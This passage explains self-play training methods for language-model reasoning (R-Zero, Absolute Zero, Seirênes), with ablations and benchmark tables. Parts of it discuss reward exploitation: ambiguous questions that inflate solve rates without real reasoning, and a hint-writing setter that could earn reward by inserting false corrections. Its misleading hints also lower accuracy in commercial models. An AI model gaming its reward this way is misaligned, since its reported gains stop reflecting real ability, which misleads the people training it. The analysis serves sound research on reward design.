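R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

Suppose the solver gives the right answer four times, one wrong answer five times and another once. The official answer is then wrong, but the setter still gets full reward and the question passes the filter. Training on it makes the solver less likely to give the right answer.

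The official answers became less reliable as training went on. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as the truth and found that 79% of the official answers were correct after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from the third.

The average maths score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The score of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. Worsening labels may partly explain the declines, though this experiment doesn't separate their effect from other causes.

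The filter helps because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths score fell by 1.7 points and its general reasoning score by 4.5. But an ambiguous question can also produce moderate agreement. If a solver is asked how many days are between Monday and Thursday, it might answer two half the time and three the other half, depending on whether it counts Thursday. R-Zero would give the setter full reward for this question.

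With a fixed answer key, the same question would get the highest possible learnability score, $p(1-p)$, as the door that opens at random does. Unlike the door, the question produces a true gradient, which pushes the solver towards whichever reading the key uses. The solve rate may therefore rise without any improvement in reasoning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, calls uncertainty alone an "often unreliable proxy" for what its solver needs to learn, which is how to use tools.

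### Does the setter need training?

Two of these systems also ran with a setter that was not trained to write problems. The table gives the solver's average benchmark score in each case, on maths for R-Zero and on maths and coding for Absolute Zero.

| System and model | Before training | Untrained setter | Trained setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
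| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

(Huang and colleagues give the result for the trained Qwen3-4B as 49.9 in one place and 49.1 in others.)

Training the setter with its own reward accounted for only 20% of the solver's gain in Absolute Zero, compared with about 30% in R-Zero on Qwen3-8B and roughly 70% on the other three models. This may be because Absolute Zero uses the same network for both roles, so the setter changes as the solver learns even without a reward of its own, while R-Zero's setter is a separate model.

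Wei and colleagues tested the setter's reward more directly by replacing it with 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of how often the solver succeeded. The solver did almost as well. They suggest that a solve rate based on a few tries is too noisy to guide the setter, and that problems of the wrong difficulty waste time but do no harm.

The setter's instructions made a clearer difference. When the setter was told only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least. The solver learned most when the setter was told to remove large pieces of code or reverse past changes.

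The experiment doesn't show that a failure reward would have worked equally well, because rewarding the setter for the solver's failures creates an incentive to find bugs the solver can't fix, which a reward for validity alone does not.

### Hints that leave the problem solvable

Seirênes takes maths problems with known answers from existing collections, so the setter can't write an impossible one. A single model plays both setter and solver. The solver first tries each problem eight times without a hint. The setter then writes two misleading hints, and the solver tries the problem eight more times with each.

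The setter's reward for a hint is the amount by which the hint lowers the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in seven of eight tries without the hint and two of eight with it, the reward is 0.625. The reward can't be above zero if the solver never succeeds without the hint, so the setter gets credit only for failures on problems that the solver sometimes solves without it. The solver trains on its tries both with and without hints.

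The hints usually start with a sound step and then add a false one. One problem is to count the numbers below 1,000 that keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows all their digits. For example, the smallest base for 72 is 8, and 72 read in base 8 is 58, so 72 doesn't count. The hint is to consider only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. In one try, the solver rejected this and reached the correct answer, 279. In another, it also called the hint wrong but answered 271, because it left out the numbers from 1 to 8.

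A solver can always ignore a hint, so the best achievable solve rate with the hint is at least as high as the current rate without it. The setter's reward is therefore a conservative estimate of regret. PAIRED needs a second agent for this comparison, while Seirênes uses the same model without the hint.

Subtracting the solve rate without a hint does not change which hint is best, however, because for any given problem that rate is the same whichever hint the setter writes. The best hint is still the one that makes the solver fail most often, as it would be under a minimax reward. The subtraction also has little effect on the average direction of the setter's updates, and would have none without the method's adjustment for hint length. It mainly makes the updates less noisy.

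Seirênes is thus close to a minimax adversary with a well-chosen uncertainty set. The problems stay solvable because the setter controls only the hint. Zhang and colleagues report no ablation with a pure failure reward and leave other rewards for the setter to future work. By this argument, a pure failure reward would probably do about as well here, but it would be much riskier if the setter could also choose the problem.

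They compared Seirênes with DAPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, on the same training budget. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, tested without hints.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Extra tries don't seem to explain the lead. In a separate 40-hour comparison on identical hardware, DAPO also had 24 tries per problem, all without hints. Seirênes still learned faster and finished with a higher score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition for American school students.

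Hints written before training helped less, even when they came from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The solver gradually learned to resist them. With fixed hints from the original Qwen3-4B, the share of training steps in which hints lowered the solve rate by more than 5 points fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. With Seirênes, the share rose slightly, from 18.4% to 20.4%. Its adaptive setter thus kept finding weaknesses, but in most steps its hints did not lower the solve rate by more than 5 points.

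Some of the resistance carried over to other tests. Irrelevant text lowered the trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over three benchmarks, compared with 10.5 before training. On the elementary maths benchmark, the drop stayed at about 3 points.

The trained setter's hints also misled larger commercial models, lowering GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. This test didn't include hints from an untrained setter, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from training.

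Marking can still go wrong when the problem and its answer are fixed. If a collection contains a wrong answer, a solver that reasons correctly fails with or without the hint. The setter gets no reward for this, but the solver may still learn the error. A hint could also change the question, such as by claiming that the limit of 1,000 is a misprint for 100. A sensible reader might accept that, but the answer key would stay the same, so training would teach the solver to ignore the correction. The hints that Zhang and colleagues describe contain false reasoning rather than false corrections, but if the reward depends only on the drop in the solve rate, the setter can earn it with either.
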